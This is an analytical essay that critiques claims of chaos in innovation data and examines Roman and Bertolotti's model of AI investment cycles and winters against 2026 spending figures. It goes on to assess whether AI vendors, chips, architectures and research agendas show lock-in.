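Tu (2002), in *A Chaotic View on Industrial and Technological Change*, counted monthly US patent applications in three industries from January 1981 to December 2000 and used the Lyapunov exponent as the indicator of chaos. Hung, Li and Tu (2004), in *以混沌觀點探討產業發展* ("Industrial development from the viewpoint of chaos"), describe identifying the industries by whether a patent's claims contained the word "software", "semiconductor" or "DNA".

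They found a positive exponent for part of each industry's record and concluded that all three industries had passed through a bifurcation from negative to positive exponents. The last two columns below show the neighbour rule applied to the length of each period.

| Industry | Period | Months | Exponent | Close neighbours per point if D = 2 | If D = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1992–1996 | 60 | 0.1722 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
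| Semiconductors | 1988–1997 | 120 | 0.1434 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Biotechnology | 1993–1996 | 48 | 0.2924 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

These periods are too short to estimate the exponent reliably, unless the attractor is very simple. They are certainly too short to justify reporting it to four decimal places, or to infer, as Hung, Li and Tu do, that biotechnology was more competitive because its exponent was the highest. An estimate that varies by chance will also be negative in some periods and positive in others, even without a bifurcation.

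Noise could produce exponents of this size. Measuring the 40-fold separation in the random example after 20 months instead of one would give an exponent of 0.18 per month, close to the figure for software. Monthly counts also vary by chance. If an industry averages 100 independent applications a month, this variation is about 10 per cent, which hides any finer structure in the attractor.

The record also contains at least one structural break. The United States changed how it calculated patent terms for applications filed on or after 8 June 1995, and applicants rushed to file before that date. All three periods include this surge. The use of a word such as "software" in patent claims can also change because lawyers draft claims differently, even if the rate of invention stays the same.

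Hung, Li and Tu report path dependence as well. A positive exponent is not evidence for this, since a chaotic system can be ergodic.

Later work used longer records. *Is small actually big?* (Hung and Tu, 2014) applied the correlation dimension and the Lyapunov exponent to patents on electronic displays from 1976 to 2010, and compared the results with patent citation patterns. *Fish in Turbulence?* (Lai, 2013) looked for chaos in printer technology over the same years. Thirty-five years give 420 monthly values, enough to follow errors on an attractor of dimension 2 but not 3. But a longer record is more likely to include a change of regime. Flat panels replaced cathode-ray tubes during these years, so the displays of 1976 and 2010 may not belong to the same attractor. Citations can help date such a change, but they can't show that chaos caused it.

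*Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) cites a 2011 paper by Hung and Tu as revealing chaotic dynamics in the semiconductor, software and biotechnology industries. The exponents from 2004 are too weak to support such a firm claim.

### Equations that happen to be chaotic

Meneceur, Lignon and Rosalie (2025), in *Topological characterisation of a chaotic attractor with an additional branch*, took a different approach, and searched for equations that could link several economic series. Their data are not about innovation. They used 30 years of quarterly figures, about 120 for each series, on French unemployment (x), inflation (y) and the exchange rate (z). They rescaled each series to run from 0 to 1, drew smooth curves through the points, and had a program called GPoM generate many candidate models. With rounded coefficients, the one they chose is

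dx/dt = −15.2 + 12.6z + 12.3z² + 38.2y − 51.3yz

dy/dt = 11.3z − 11.2z² − 4.6x

dz/dt = −5.2xz + 10.5xy

The terms containing y in the first equation imply that higher inflation raises unemployment when the exchange rate is in the lower three-quarters of its range and reduces unemployment when it is in the top quarter. The equations have a chaotic attractor that stretches and folds trajectories in the same basic way as the Rössler attractor, a standard example from 1976. Trajectories separate and mix where unemployment and inflation are both high, so Meneceur and colleagues suggest that stagflation can lead to chaos.

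The paper states that its model can't fit the data and was not meant for forecasting. Its main evidence that the model resembles the data is that both mostly move clockwise on a graph of unemployment against inflation, but many non-chaotic models would do the same.

Meneceur and colleagues argue that proving chaos requires a deterministic model, and that their equations are one. Their proof shows that the equations are chaotic, but to show that the French economy is chaotic, they would also need evidence that it follows these equations or others with the same kind of attractor.

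Searching through many candidate models makes a chaotic one easier to find. If each equation can contain a constant and any linear or quadratic term, there are 30 possible terms in total and about a billion ways to choose among them. Some of these models will be chaotic even if the data are random. Smoothing also removes abrupt movements that might have been noise, and the extra points on the curves are not new observations.

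*Research on the Accumulation Effect Model of Technological Innovation in Textile Industry* (Zuo, 2022) is an extreme case. It adopts the logistic map by analogy with insect populations, with new products replacing old ones as one generation of insects replaces another, and limited money playing the role of limited food. Zuo argues that the industry is chaotic because nobody can predict which garment will succeed, and because innovations arrive roughly according to a Poisson distribution. But a Poisson process is random, while chaos is deterministic, so the Poisson arrivals are evidence for a different explanation.

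In Zuo's model, r is the product of an industry coefficient and a measure of government regulation. The coefficient comes from nine years of Chinese data, but regulation isn't measured independently and can take any value up to 10. In the case most favourable to chaos, which combines the research growth of 2011 with the patent growth of 2014, chaos begins at a regulation value of 3.77. With figures from any single year, regulation would have to be at least 5 for chaos to begin. The data therefore can't show whether the textile industry is above the threshold for chaos.

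### What a convincing test would need

A convincing test for chaos would need a stationary series, meaning one whose statistical properties stay the same over time. Researchers can sometimes remove a trend, for example by studying growth rates, but this often amplifies measurement noise, and it can't correct for a fundamental change in the industry partway through the series. The series should also be long enough for the system to return to similar states many times, and the estimates should stay about the same when researchers use only half of the data.

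The estimated rule should then forecast data that played no part in estimating it. If the exponent for software really is 0.17 per month, small forecast errors should double about every four months. A noisy linear process has a different pattern, because its errors grow quickly at first and then more slowly. Here are two forecasts that are equally good one month ahead, with errors as a percentage of the series' standard deviation:

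| Months ahead | Chaotic rule, exponent 0.1722 | Noisy linear process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 |
| 9 | 20 | 15 |
| 13 | 40 | 18 |

The two are almost the same at five months and clearly different only after about nine. A five-year record allows only four separate 13-month forecasts, even if researchers knew the rule in advance and could use every month for testing.

The chaotic model should also forecast better than a linear model with noise, after correcting for the number of models the researchers tried. An accurate short-range forecast is not enough, because next month's patent count is usually close to this month's under either model.

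## A chaotic model of AI investment and AI winters

Patent records are too short to show whether innovation is chaotic, but a mathematical model can show how a technology market might become chaotic. In November 2025, Roman and Bertolotti published such a model in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* to find the conditions that could lead to another "AI winter", a period when funding and interest fall sharply. They first model how technologies help one another grow, then how investment responds to demand for a single product, and finally combine the two.

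### Technologies that raise one another's ceilings

In the diffusion model, each technology i has a level yᵢ, which can stand for its performance, its production or the demand for it. The level follows a logistic curve towards a ceiling uᵢ, the capacity of its market, and related technologies can raise that ceiling:

dyᵢ/dt = r yᵢ (1 − yᵢ/uᵢ)

duᵢ/dt = σ × max(0, Σ yₖ − yᵢ)

The sum covers the technologies k linked to i. The simulations have ten technologies, each linked to five others on average. The growth rate is r, and the diffusion rate σ measures how strongly related technologies raise the ceiling. The ceiling cannot fall, because the second equation replaces negative values with zero. Roman and Bertolotti compare this to microprocessors, whose clock speeds levelled off before multi-core designs brought further growth.

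The journal version of Roman and Bertolotti (2025) prints the sum in the second equation without inner brackets, so yᵢ could be subtracted once for each neighbour or only once in total. If a technology and its five neighbours are all at 30, the first reading gives differences of zero and the ceiling stays constant, while the second gives a sum of 150 − 30 = 120 and the ceiling keeps rising. Only the first reading fits the results, because technologies in the simulations can stagnate. Under the second, they never could, since equal neighbours would keep raising one another's ceilings.

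The first reading also explains why fast growth with little diffusion leads to early stagnation at a low level, a finding Roman and Bertolotti call somewhat surprising. Ceilings rise only while technologies are at different levels. Fast growth takes all the technologies to their ceilings quickly, so the differences disappear before much diffusion has happened. Doubling both r and σ would make everything happen twice as fast and change nothing else, so the final level depends only on the ratio σ/r.

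The paper compares fast growth with little diffusion to private AI development, with its takeovers and strict intellectual property, and slow growth with a lot of diffusion to universities. This is an interpretation rather than a result, because nothing in the equations represents a company or a patent.

### Supply, demand and investment in one market

The second model describes one product, with supply x, demand y and investment z:

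dx/dt = bz − dx

dy/dt = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy

dz/dt = αxy − cz

Sales, αxy, use up demand and attract investment. Investment adds to supply, and demand then recovers towards the market's capacity, u. Since sales reduce y, it is best understood as unmet demand. The structure comes from predator-prey models, with supply as the predator. Roman and Bertolotti set b = 0.025, c = d = 0.05, r = 0.01 and u = 100, and vary α, which they call the investment rate.

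We can find the steady state by setting all three equations to zero. The first gives z = dx/b. Putting this into the third gives αxy = cdx/b, so

y = cd/(bα) = 0.1/α

The second equation then gives x = (r/α)(1 − y/u). Supply is positive only if y is below u, which requires α above 0.1/u, or 0.001 at a capacity of 100. If α is lower than this, sales attract too little investment to replace the supply that decays, and the product disappears from the market.

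The steady state must also be stable. If s is unmet demand as a share of capacity, y/u, the standard stability test shows that small disturbances die out only if

s(c + d)(c + d + rs) > cd(1 − s)

With these parameters, the market is stable if s is above about 0.197. Since y = 0.1/α, this means α has to be below 0.508/u. At a capacity of 100, the threshold is 0.00508, which matches the value of about 0.005 that Roman and Bertolotti calculate. Above this threshold, supply, demand and investment go through regular booms and busts. This change from a steady state to a cycle is called a Hopf bifurcation.

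The model uses the same α for how fast supply meets demand and how fast sales attract investment. This doesn't affect the threshold, which depends only on how investment responds.

Roman and Bertolotti calculate the threshold only for a capacity of 100, but some arithmetic with their formula shows what happens as a market grows. The threshold is inversely proportional to capacity, so a market can become unstable even if investors never change how they respond to sales. At α = 0.001:

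| Capacity | Unmet demand in the steady state | Share of capacity | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100% | Supply cannot quite survive |
| 200 | 100 | 50% | Steady |
| 400 | 100 | 25% | Steady |
| 508 | 100 | 20% | Oscillation begins |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | Booms and busts |

In a larger market, steady-state supply is higher but unmet demand is not, so unmet demand is a smaller share of capacity. When demand is near the ceiling, any rise soon slows, which dampens fluctuations. Far below the ceiling, little slows a rise, and investment and supply overshoot because they respond late.

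The first cycles last about 450 time units. Roman and Bertolotti don't say how long a time unit is, so a cycle would last about nine years if the unit is a week, or 37 years if it is a month. They say they chose the parameters to illustrate typical behaviour and did not calibrate them to a real market.

### Ten connected markets

In the combined model, each of the ten technologies has its own supply, demand and investment, and its capacity can grow by diffusion from its neighbours. With α = 0.001 and σ = 0.001, the markets overshoot once and then settle. Raising σ to 0.005 causes irregular booms and busts, and raising α instead has a similar effect.

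The single-market arithmetic suggests why. Capacity starts at 100 and grows as long as unmet demand differs between technologies. If σ is low, demand evens out before capacity reaches about 508, and growth stops. If σ is high, capacity passes 508 first. The markets then start to boom at different times, which creates new differences between them and raises capacity further. Since capacity can't fall, the markets can't return to the stable range. This fits what Roman and Bertolotti observed: capacity settles in the steady regime but keeps growing in the other regime, where each boom is generally larger than the last.

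The test for chaos compared two runs of the model at α = 0.001 and σ = 0.005, with starting demands that differed by 0.01. The runs moved apart exponentially, with a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.001 per time unit. At that rate, a small error doubles about every 700 time units, which is roughly one and a half times the length of the shortest cycles.

This exponent covers a limited period in which capacity was still growing, so some of the separation between runs may come from growth rather than chaos, just as the gap between two unequal bank balances widens when both earn the same interest. Growth could easily be fast enough to have this effect. If each of a technology's five neighbours has unmet demand 100 higher than its own, its capacity rises by 2.5 per time unit. At a capacity of 1,000, that is a growth rate of 0.0025, more than twice the exponent. A better test would measure the difference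 between runs relative to the size of the booms.

The map of regimes is even weaker evidence. It shows the difference between maximum and minimum average demand for each combination of α and σ, and labels the region with large swings as chaotic. But regular cycles of the same size would look identical on this map.

The model can't have a chaotic attractor if a single market has only the steady states and regular cycles that Roman and Bertolotti found. The technologies affect one another only through capacity. If capacity stopped growing, each market would behave as it does alone, and the average of ten regular cycles of different lengths can be irregular without chaos. If capacity never stopped growing, the motion would be unbounded. The model could still have transient chaos, which is what Roman and Bertolotti claim.

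They report that the chaotic phase ends when demand collapses to zero. In the equations, however, demand can't stay at zero, because whatever demand is left grows again by about 1 per cent per time unit once supply has decayed. A boom only makes the remaining demand extremely small. At α = 0.001, we calculate from the equations that a boom with total sales of 1,000 divides unmet demand by up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and that recovery takes at least about 1,000 time units. After sales of 10,000, the factor is up to e¹⁰⁰ and recovery takes at least 10,000 time units.

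As written, the model produces winters that get longer as the market grows, but none of them is permanent. A graph that stops before the recovery would still show demand at zero. After a large enough boom, a computer could also round the remaining demand down to zero, and the simulated market would then never recover.

Roman and Bertolotti also compared networks of the same size and average number of links. When a few technologies were hubs with many links, booms and busts began at lower values of σ and α than when links were spread evenly. They suggest that hubs synchronize and amplify local booms.

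### Whether more diffusion would help

Roman and Bertolotti recommend slower investment and more diffusion, through open standards, interoperability and shared knowledge. The call for more diffusion is hard to reconcile with their combined model, in which more diffusion turns a steady state into boom and bust. Their case for diffusion comes from their first model, which can't produce a bust because it has no supply or investment.

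They partly answer this by distinguishing the strength of diffusion from the shape of the network. Open standards could raise the threshold for instability by spreading links more evenly and making hubs less important, while consolidation around a few platforms would lower it.

But they also say that open standards increase connectivity, which pushes the market towards instability. The net effect depends on which change is larger, and they don't measure either for any real policy. Removing hubs isn't always enough, because the irregular booms at σ = 0.005 occurred in a network where links were already spread evenly. The network argument therefore shows only that the advice could work within the model.

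An earlier model led to a different conclusion because diffusion works differently in it. Roman and Bertolotti (2023), in *Global history, the emergence of chaos and inducing sustainability in networks*, studied societies that exhaust their natural resources if they extract them too fast. Diffusion represents migration, so one society's gain is another's loss. In one network, a single sustainable society was linked to several unsustainable ones. When the unsustainable societies extracted resources at 1.5 times the critical rate, some migration rates brought the whole network to a steady state.

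In the AI model, a technology gains capacity when its neighbours have more demand, but the neighbours lose nothing. Diffusion therefore always enlarges the total market, and larger markets are less stable. Roman and Bertolotti assumed that neighbours lose nothing so that technological development would never go backwards, and whether diffusion is destabilizing depends on this assumption. It is reasonable for technical knowledge but less so for market size, which can shrink when a substitute appears.

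The advice to invest more slowly has better support. Halving α from 0.001 to 0.0005 doubles the capacity at which a single market starts to oscillate, from 508 to 1,016. It also doubles the capacity needed for supply to survive, from 100 to 200, so too much caution can prevent a new market from forming. The proposal that governments fund basic research during downturns may also be sensible, but no term in the equations represents it.

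### NFTs and the AI winter of the 1980s

The main comparison with real data uses non-fungible tokens (NFTs), digital certificates of ownership traded online. The data set contains 6.1 million transactions from June 2017 to April 2021. Roman and Bertolotti place graphs of trading in collections such as CryptoKitties beside their simulation and point out that both have growing peaks early on and sharp collapses.

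They made this comparison by eye, without fitting the parameters to the data, forecasting later trades or checking whether a random process could produce similar graphs. They also use the number of transactions as a proxy for demand, y, but transactions are sales, which correspond to αxy in the model. Sales and demand can move in opposite directions, since in the model sales are still rising when unmet demand has begun to fall.

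The comparison with the AI winter of the 1980s uses no data series. The boom before that winter was largely about expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Roman and Bertolotti write that industry and governments spent heavily, but that this spending collapsed once the limitations of these systems became clear. They identify four parallels with their models: excessive investment, research concentrated in a few firms and laboratories with little openness, too much dependence on one approach, and demand based on hype.

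The second and third parallels suggest different outcomes. Concentrated research corresponds to low diffusion, which in the combined model favours a steady market, while dependence on one approach corresponds to strong links between technologies, which favour boom and bust. If the 1980s can count as an example of both, the model would fit almost any history.

The model also differs from the history of expert systems in what causes the bust. In the model, demand falls because supply has met it, but Roman and Bertolotti themselves say that buyers left because the products didn't perform as they had hoped. The model can't represent this disappointment because it has no variable for how well a product works or how well people expect it to work. They acknowledge that past winters also had deeper intellectual causes, and they present their model as a complement to those explanations. They also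 say that it can't predict when a winter will come.

### AI spending and revenue in 2026

Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft account for much of the current investment in data centres. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) puts their combined capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 at $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts it at over $210 billion, and their planned spending for the whole year at between $720 billion and $740 billion, up from a little over $640 billion in January.

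Cloud revenue is the closest match to this spending, although it includes much that isn't AI and leaves out Meta, which earns its money from advertising. In the same quarter, according to Business Standard, revenue rose by 39 per cent to $46 billion at Amazon Web Services and by 103 per cent to $30.7 billion at Google Cloud. Microsoft's Azure revenue rose by 48 per cent to $33.2 billion, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). The three businesses' combined revenue rose by roughly 56 per cent to about $110 billion, while the four companies' capital spending rose by 83 per cent.

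The companies can no longer pay for all this out of current earnings. The Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* reports that they spent $496.7 billion on data centres and other fixed assets in the first nine months of 2026, while their operations brought in $498 billion. A year earlier, operations had brought in $144 billion more than the companies spent on these assets. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the combined third-quarter free cash flow of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from $36.4 billion in 2025 to minus $45.2 billion in 2026.

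Companies have filled part of the gap by borrowing. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027. Investors have become nervous, and the four companies lost about $900 billion in market value after announcing their results.

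Most of these figures can't distinguish the model from an ordinary investment bubble, in which people invest because they expect high returns and stop when they no longer expect them. In both cases, spending rises quickly and then falls. The model doesn't include share prices, bonds or cash flow.

| Evidence | Roman and Bertolotti's model | Ordinary bubble | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
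| Capital spending | Rises fast, then falls | Rises fast, then falls | Up 83 per cent in a year |
| Investment compared with sales | Grows faster than sales only when sales growth has been slowing | Can grow faster at any time if expectations are high | Growing faster than cloud revenue |
| Unmet demand just before investment falls | Already falling | Can still be high | High, but investment has not fallen |

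In the model, investment depends only on past sales, so comparing the two helps test it. After the early stages of a market, investment can grow faster than sales only if sales growth has been slowing. That fits poorly with cloud computing in a year when Google's cloud revenue doubled. Companies that borrow to build ahead of their sales are acting on expectations, which the model leaves out. This is only moderate evidence against the model, because cloud revenue is a poor measure of AI sales and one year is a short record.

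Unmet demand would be the most useful evidence at a turning point. In the model, unmet demand always peaks first, followed by sales, then investment and finally supply. A bubble, however, can burst while customers are still waiting, because lenders or shareholders lose patience. Business Standard reports that Google has more demand for its data centres than it can satisfy, and Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, also describes demand for AI as strong. If the companies cut their investment sharply while demand was still this strong, that would be evidence for a bubble and against the model. If waiting lists disappeared first and revenue then fell while companies were still expanding, the model would look much more plausible.

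Microsoft did lower its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October, but Fitzgerald attributes this to other firms delivering capacity late, which fits neither pattern.

If the events of an AI downturn happened in the order the model predicts, that would support only the model's account of supply and demand, not its claim that the cycles are chaotic. A single market with a regular cycle would produce the same order. Evidence for chaos would have to come from many cycles, and AI has had very few.

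## Where AI development shows lock-in and where it does not

A boom or a winter affects the whole AI industry, while lock-in concerns which options within the industry win. To describe AI with an urn, we have to decide what counts as a ball and what the colours stand for. At least four choices make sense:

| Level | A ball | What reinforces a lead | Undoing a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model vendors | A customer, or a sum of money spent | Habit, software built around one vendor's model, revenue that pays for the next model | Often cheap, since the next request can go to another vendor |
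| Chips and their software | A chip bought, or a program written for it | Code libraries, tools and experienced programmers | Chips wear out in a few years, but someone has to rewrite the programs |
| Architectures | A model trained with a given design | Hardware and code tuned to the design, and knowledge of how to train it | Possible with each new model, but the tuning is lost |
| Research agendas | A paper on a given topic | Colleagues, funding, data sets and citations | A researcher can pick another topic for the next paper |

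### Turnover at the top

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of how capable language models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by June 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 held the longest since GPT-4, at 98 days.

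Much of this turnover, which looks like the opposite of lock-in, is OpenAI replacing its own models. According to Epoch AI's published scores and release dates, an OpenAI model was on top for all but about six weeks between September 2024 and June 2026, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro led. A company that released a slightly better model every seven weeks would produce the same median time at the top without ever losing the lead. At the country level, Epoch AI finds that every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind.

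OpenAI's lead was also very small at times. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with an uncertainty of several points in each score. The top score has been rising by 14 points a year, so the gap equaled about a week of progress. Epoch AI acknowledges that several stays at the top would be longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. It also calculates the ranking in retrospect, so customers at the time may have thought a different model was ahead.

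Customers who don't buy the best model give up fairly little. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. The economist DeLong argues in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that if the top model's edge has shrunk from 26 to 6 per cent, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market. The percentages mean little, because the index has no natural zero. DeLong also overlooks that similar products can still produce a monopoly. On Arthur's island, the two sides of the road are equally good, but everyone ends up driving on the same side. Similar quality makes lock-in less likely only if customers have little reason to choose a product because it is popular.

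### Customers who can leave

An urn model describes shares of customers or spending, so a capability ranking can't show whether the market is locked in. A vendor can fall behind in capability for two months and keep customers who have built their software around its model. It can also lead and win few customers because its price is too high.

Cloud computing is a related market with published revenues, and many companies use AI models through cloud services. The revenues and growth rates that Business Standard and InternetUA reported for the third quarter of 2026 give these shares of the three largest companies' combined revenue:

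| | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 | Share of the year's growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 47% | 42% | 33% |
| Microsoft Azure | 32% | 30% | 27% |
| Google Cloud | 21% | 28% | 40% |

The last column is a rough equivalent of the urn function. Amazon had the largest share of the market but won a much smaller share of the new spending, so its lead shrank. This is evidence against lock-in across the whole market, although existing customers may still be tied to Amazon, whose revenue also grew. A single year of growth may also depend on which company had data centres ready, and much of this revenue has nothing to do with AI.

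In an urn, every ball stays forever. To see what happens when customers can leave, suppose that the number of customers grows at a rate g and that each existing customer reconsiders at a rate s. If new and reconsidering customers choose red with probability f(x), red's share changes at the rate

dx/dt = (g + s)[f(x) − x]

With s = 0, this is the ordinary urn in a market that grows exponentially. Suppose a vendor with 60 per cent of customers falls behind and now wins only 30 per cent of choices. If nobody switches, the vendor keeps its majority for more than four years when the market grows by 10 per cent a year, and for seven months when the market doubles every year. If existing customers in the doubling market also reconsider four times a year on average, the majority lasts about a month.

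Growth and switching change how fast a vendor's share moves, but where it ends up still depends on where f crosses the diagonal. If customers strongly favour the popular vendor, a fast-growing market reaches monopoly sooner. But easy switching probably also flattens f, because customers who can leave next month have less reason to care which vendor will have the most users next year. Past choices also stop accumulating when customers can switch, so a large base of past customers no longer delays a reversal.

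Switching costs differ a lot between customers. Someone who asks a chatbot occasional questions can switch to another in seconds. A company that has tested a product thoroughly with one model has to repeat the tests when it changes models, even if connecting the new one takes only a few lines of code.

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) makes the best-known argument for lock-in within AI research. The title refers to cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

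Her main example is deep neural networks, which learn through many layers of simple connected units. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the matrix multiplications these networks need. Most specialised AI machines of the 1980s were designed for logic programming, which suited expert systems. The popular programming languages, LISP and Prolog, also suited expert systems.

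In the 2000s researchers began to train neural networks on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips for video games and animation that do many simple calculations at once. A Google project in 2012 used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and a year later other researchers did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

This history contains a lock-in and an escape from it. The older approach had machines, languages and trained students, which made it more attractive to the next researcher. It lost its lead because the video game industry had paid for a chip that happened to make deep learning much cheaper. In the urn model, this was a change in the urn function rather than a lucky run of draws. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) describes the feedback that followed, in which deep learning's success attracted investment,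 data and computing infrastructure that strengthened its position further.

Hooker expected specialised chips to make it harder to pursue ideas outside the mainstream. At the time she wrote, a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years to develop, and it was worth making only if it would be used for more than three years. Designers therefore optimised for models that were already successful. Capsule networks, a design meant to fix weaknesses in how standard networks handle rotated objects, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and on Google's AI chips (TPUs).

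Hardware also adapts to research. Hooker gives the example of removing individual connections from a trained network, which saves calculations in principle but didn't suit existing chips. When she wrote, the first chips designed for this were already on sale. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for hardware that isn't yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a market.

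Competition between chip makers resembles competition between keyboard layouts. If the number of AI chips in use doubles every year, at least half of them are always less than a year old, so the installed chips themselves do little to preserve a lead, but the software lasts longer. Nvidia's GPUs come with CUDA, a platform for programming them, and a laboratory with years of CUDA code has a reason to buy from Nvidia again, just as an office whose typists know QWERTY has a reason to buy more QWERTY keyboards.

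This reason is weaker for the largest buyers. A company that spends billions of dollars on chips can rewrite its own programs and keep the savings, like the employers in Liebowitz and Margolis's objection to the QWERTY story. Google did so when it developed TPUs. A small laboratory that depends on other people's code can't do this, so it may be locked in to a supplier that its largest competitors could leave.

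### Transformers and their alternatives

Most current language models use the transformer architecture. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies Hooker's argument to transformers and warns that chips optimised for them may lead developers to neglect text diffusion. Text diffusion produces a passage by repeatedly refining all of it instead of adding one word at a time.

Architectures have almost no installed base in the usual sense, because developers replace their models so often and could change the design each time. But if they did, they would lose the accumulated tuning of chips, code and training methods, so an architecture can keep its lead even though no individual choice lasts long.

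Image generation shows that a new method can overtake older ones despite their head start. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in small steps, were almost absent from the main AI conferences before 2021. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted about 128 papers on them in 2022 and 2,101 in 2025.

But diffusion models also run well on GPUs, so their success doesn't contradict Hooker, whose argument is about ideas that existing chips handle badly. Researchers can freely change methods within the range that the hardware supports and still find it very expensive to leave that range.

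### Research agendas

Klinger and colleagues were concerned that AI research was becoming locked in to deep learning, and cited Arthur's and David's work on how this happens. They used a program to identify the topics of AI papers posted to a large online repository up to August 2020, and measured diversity in three ways. On two measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. The third, which ignores how many papers each topic has, levelled off at a different time. Diversity fell in some of their robustness checks but not in others, so the evidence that diversity stopped rising is stronger than the evidence for the narrowing described in the paper's title.

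Research involving companies was less diverse than other research on every measure. Companies concentrated on subjects such as advertising, recommendation and GPU optimisation, while academics did relatively more on health and law. But when Klinger and colleagues compared 188 individual organisations and adjusted for how much each published, most of the estimated differences between companies and other institutions were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Some of the narrowest research programmes were at leading universities, including MIT and Stanford.

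In more recent data, computer science papers have become more alike. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and measured how much pairs of papers from the same discipline overlapped in their words and technical terms. Diversity fell almost linearly in computer science but hardly changed in physics and mathematics. The decline began well before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline to computer science converging on areas such as deep learning and generative AI.

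This doesn't necessarily mean that AI research is narrowing. If AI grew from 20 to 50 per cent of computer science papers, the chance that two randomly chosen papers were both about AI would rise from 4 to 25 per cent. The average pair would then be more alike even if AI research stayed as varied as before. The format of papers may also contribute. In the health and life sciences, much of the apparent decline disappeared once Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 standard phrases, but they report this correction only for those fields. In computer science, the proportion of papers that follow a common five-section order rose from 25 to 55 per cent.

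Individual topics change quickly. In Khanbayov and Kurban's study of 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model" up to 2022. The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, about 19 per cent of that year's papers. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences, reports that research on safety and AI agents grew while research on neural machine translation levelled off. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes language models changing the topics of conferences across computer science.

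Khanbayov and Kurban call these surges phase transitions, by analogy with physical systems that reorganise past a critical point. Rapid growth without a phase transition could also produce these counts. Papers on language models nearly tripled in 2023 and then roughly doubled each year, which looks like a sudden jump on a graph with a linear scale. Khanbayov and Kurban also tested a set of early warning signs on the surges of 2023 to 2025. The signs identified 63 per cent of the surges, but only 27 per cent of the topics they flagged went on to surge, compared with 13.5 per cent of all topics. The present agenda therefore helps only modestly in predicting the next one, which is hard to reconcile with lock-in to particular topics.

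Fast growth helps new topics here too. Of the papers in the study, 57 per cent appeared in the last three years it covers, so a topic that was rare in 2022 could still make up a large part of the total by 2025.

Whether the research agenda is locked in therefore depends on how broadly we define a colour. If each topic is a colour, machine translation and language models are different colours, and the lead changed between them within a few years. If deep learning is one colour and every other approach to AI is another, the newer topics mostly added to deep learning's share. The capability index shows the same pattern. The leading model changed often, the leading company changed much less often, and the leading country did not change.

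### Whether the dominant option is simply better

Deep learning may dominate because it works best, and the same could be true of Nvidia's chips, transformers and OpenAI's models. A single history isn't enough to tell merit from luck, as the comparison between Pólya's urn and a fixed quality showed. Hooker accepts that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded with different hardware.

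Agreement between research communities is evidence of merit only if the communities are independent, like the separate worlds in the artificial music market. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) reports that language models went from no papers at a Brazilian AI conference before 2020 to 19 per cent of papers in 2024. Their share at the five leading conferences was similar a year later. But these communities are not independent, because Brazilian researchers read the same papers and can use the same models as everyone else.

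Changes of lead among AI vendors can be used to test for lock-in. If spending moves to the new leader within a few months each time, customers are choosing on capability. If a vendor keeps its share through several periods when competitors' models are clearly better and no more expensive, switching costs or habit must be keeping its customers from leaving. The comparison should use only leads larger than the error in the index, and should include price and speed.

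One test for lock-in in chips is whether buyers pay more to avoid rewriting their software. Suppose a competitor's chip does the same work as Nvidia's for 30 per cent less. If companies with no existing code choose it and companies with a lot of CUDA code don't, the software explains the difference. If both groups still buy from Nvidia, its chips probably have other advantages, such as reliability or supply.

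Researchers need to compare architectures both at equal numbers of calculations and at equal cost. An alternative to the transformer might need 20 per cent fewer calculations to reach the same performance, but each calculation might take twice as long on current chips. It would then need 60 per cent more computing time, so developers would be right to reject it today, even though it would be better on hardware that ran both equally well. An alternative that lost both comparisons would be worse for reasons other than hardware.

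Even that result might reflect how much work each design has received, which is why Arthur's path efficiency compares technologies at equal development. To do this for architectures, researchers would have to compare how much each improves with the same amount of effort, but early improvements are usually the easiest.

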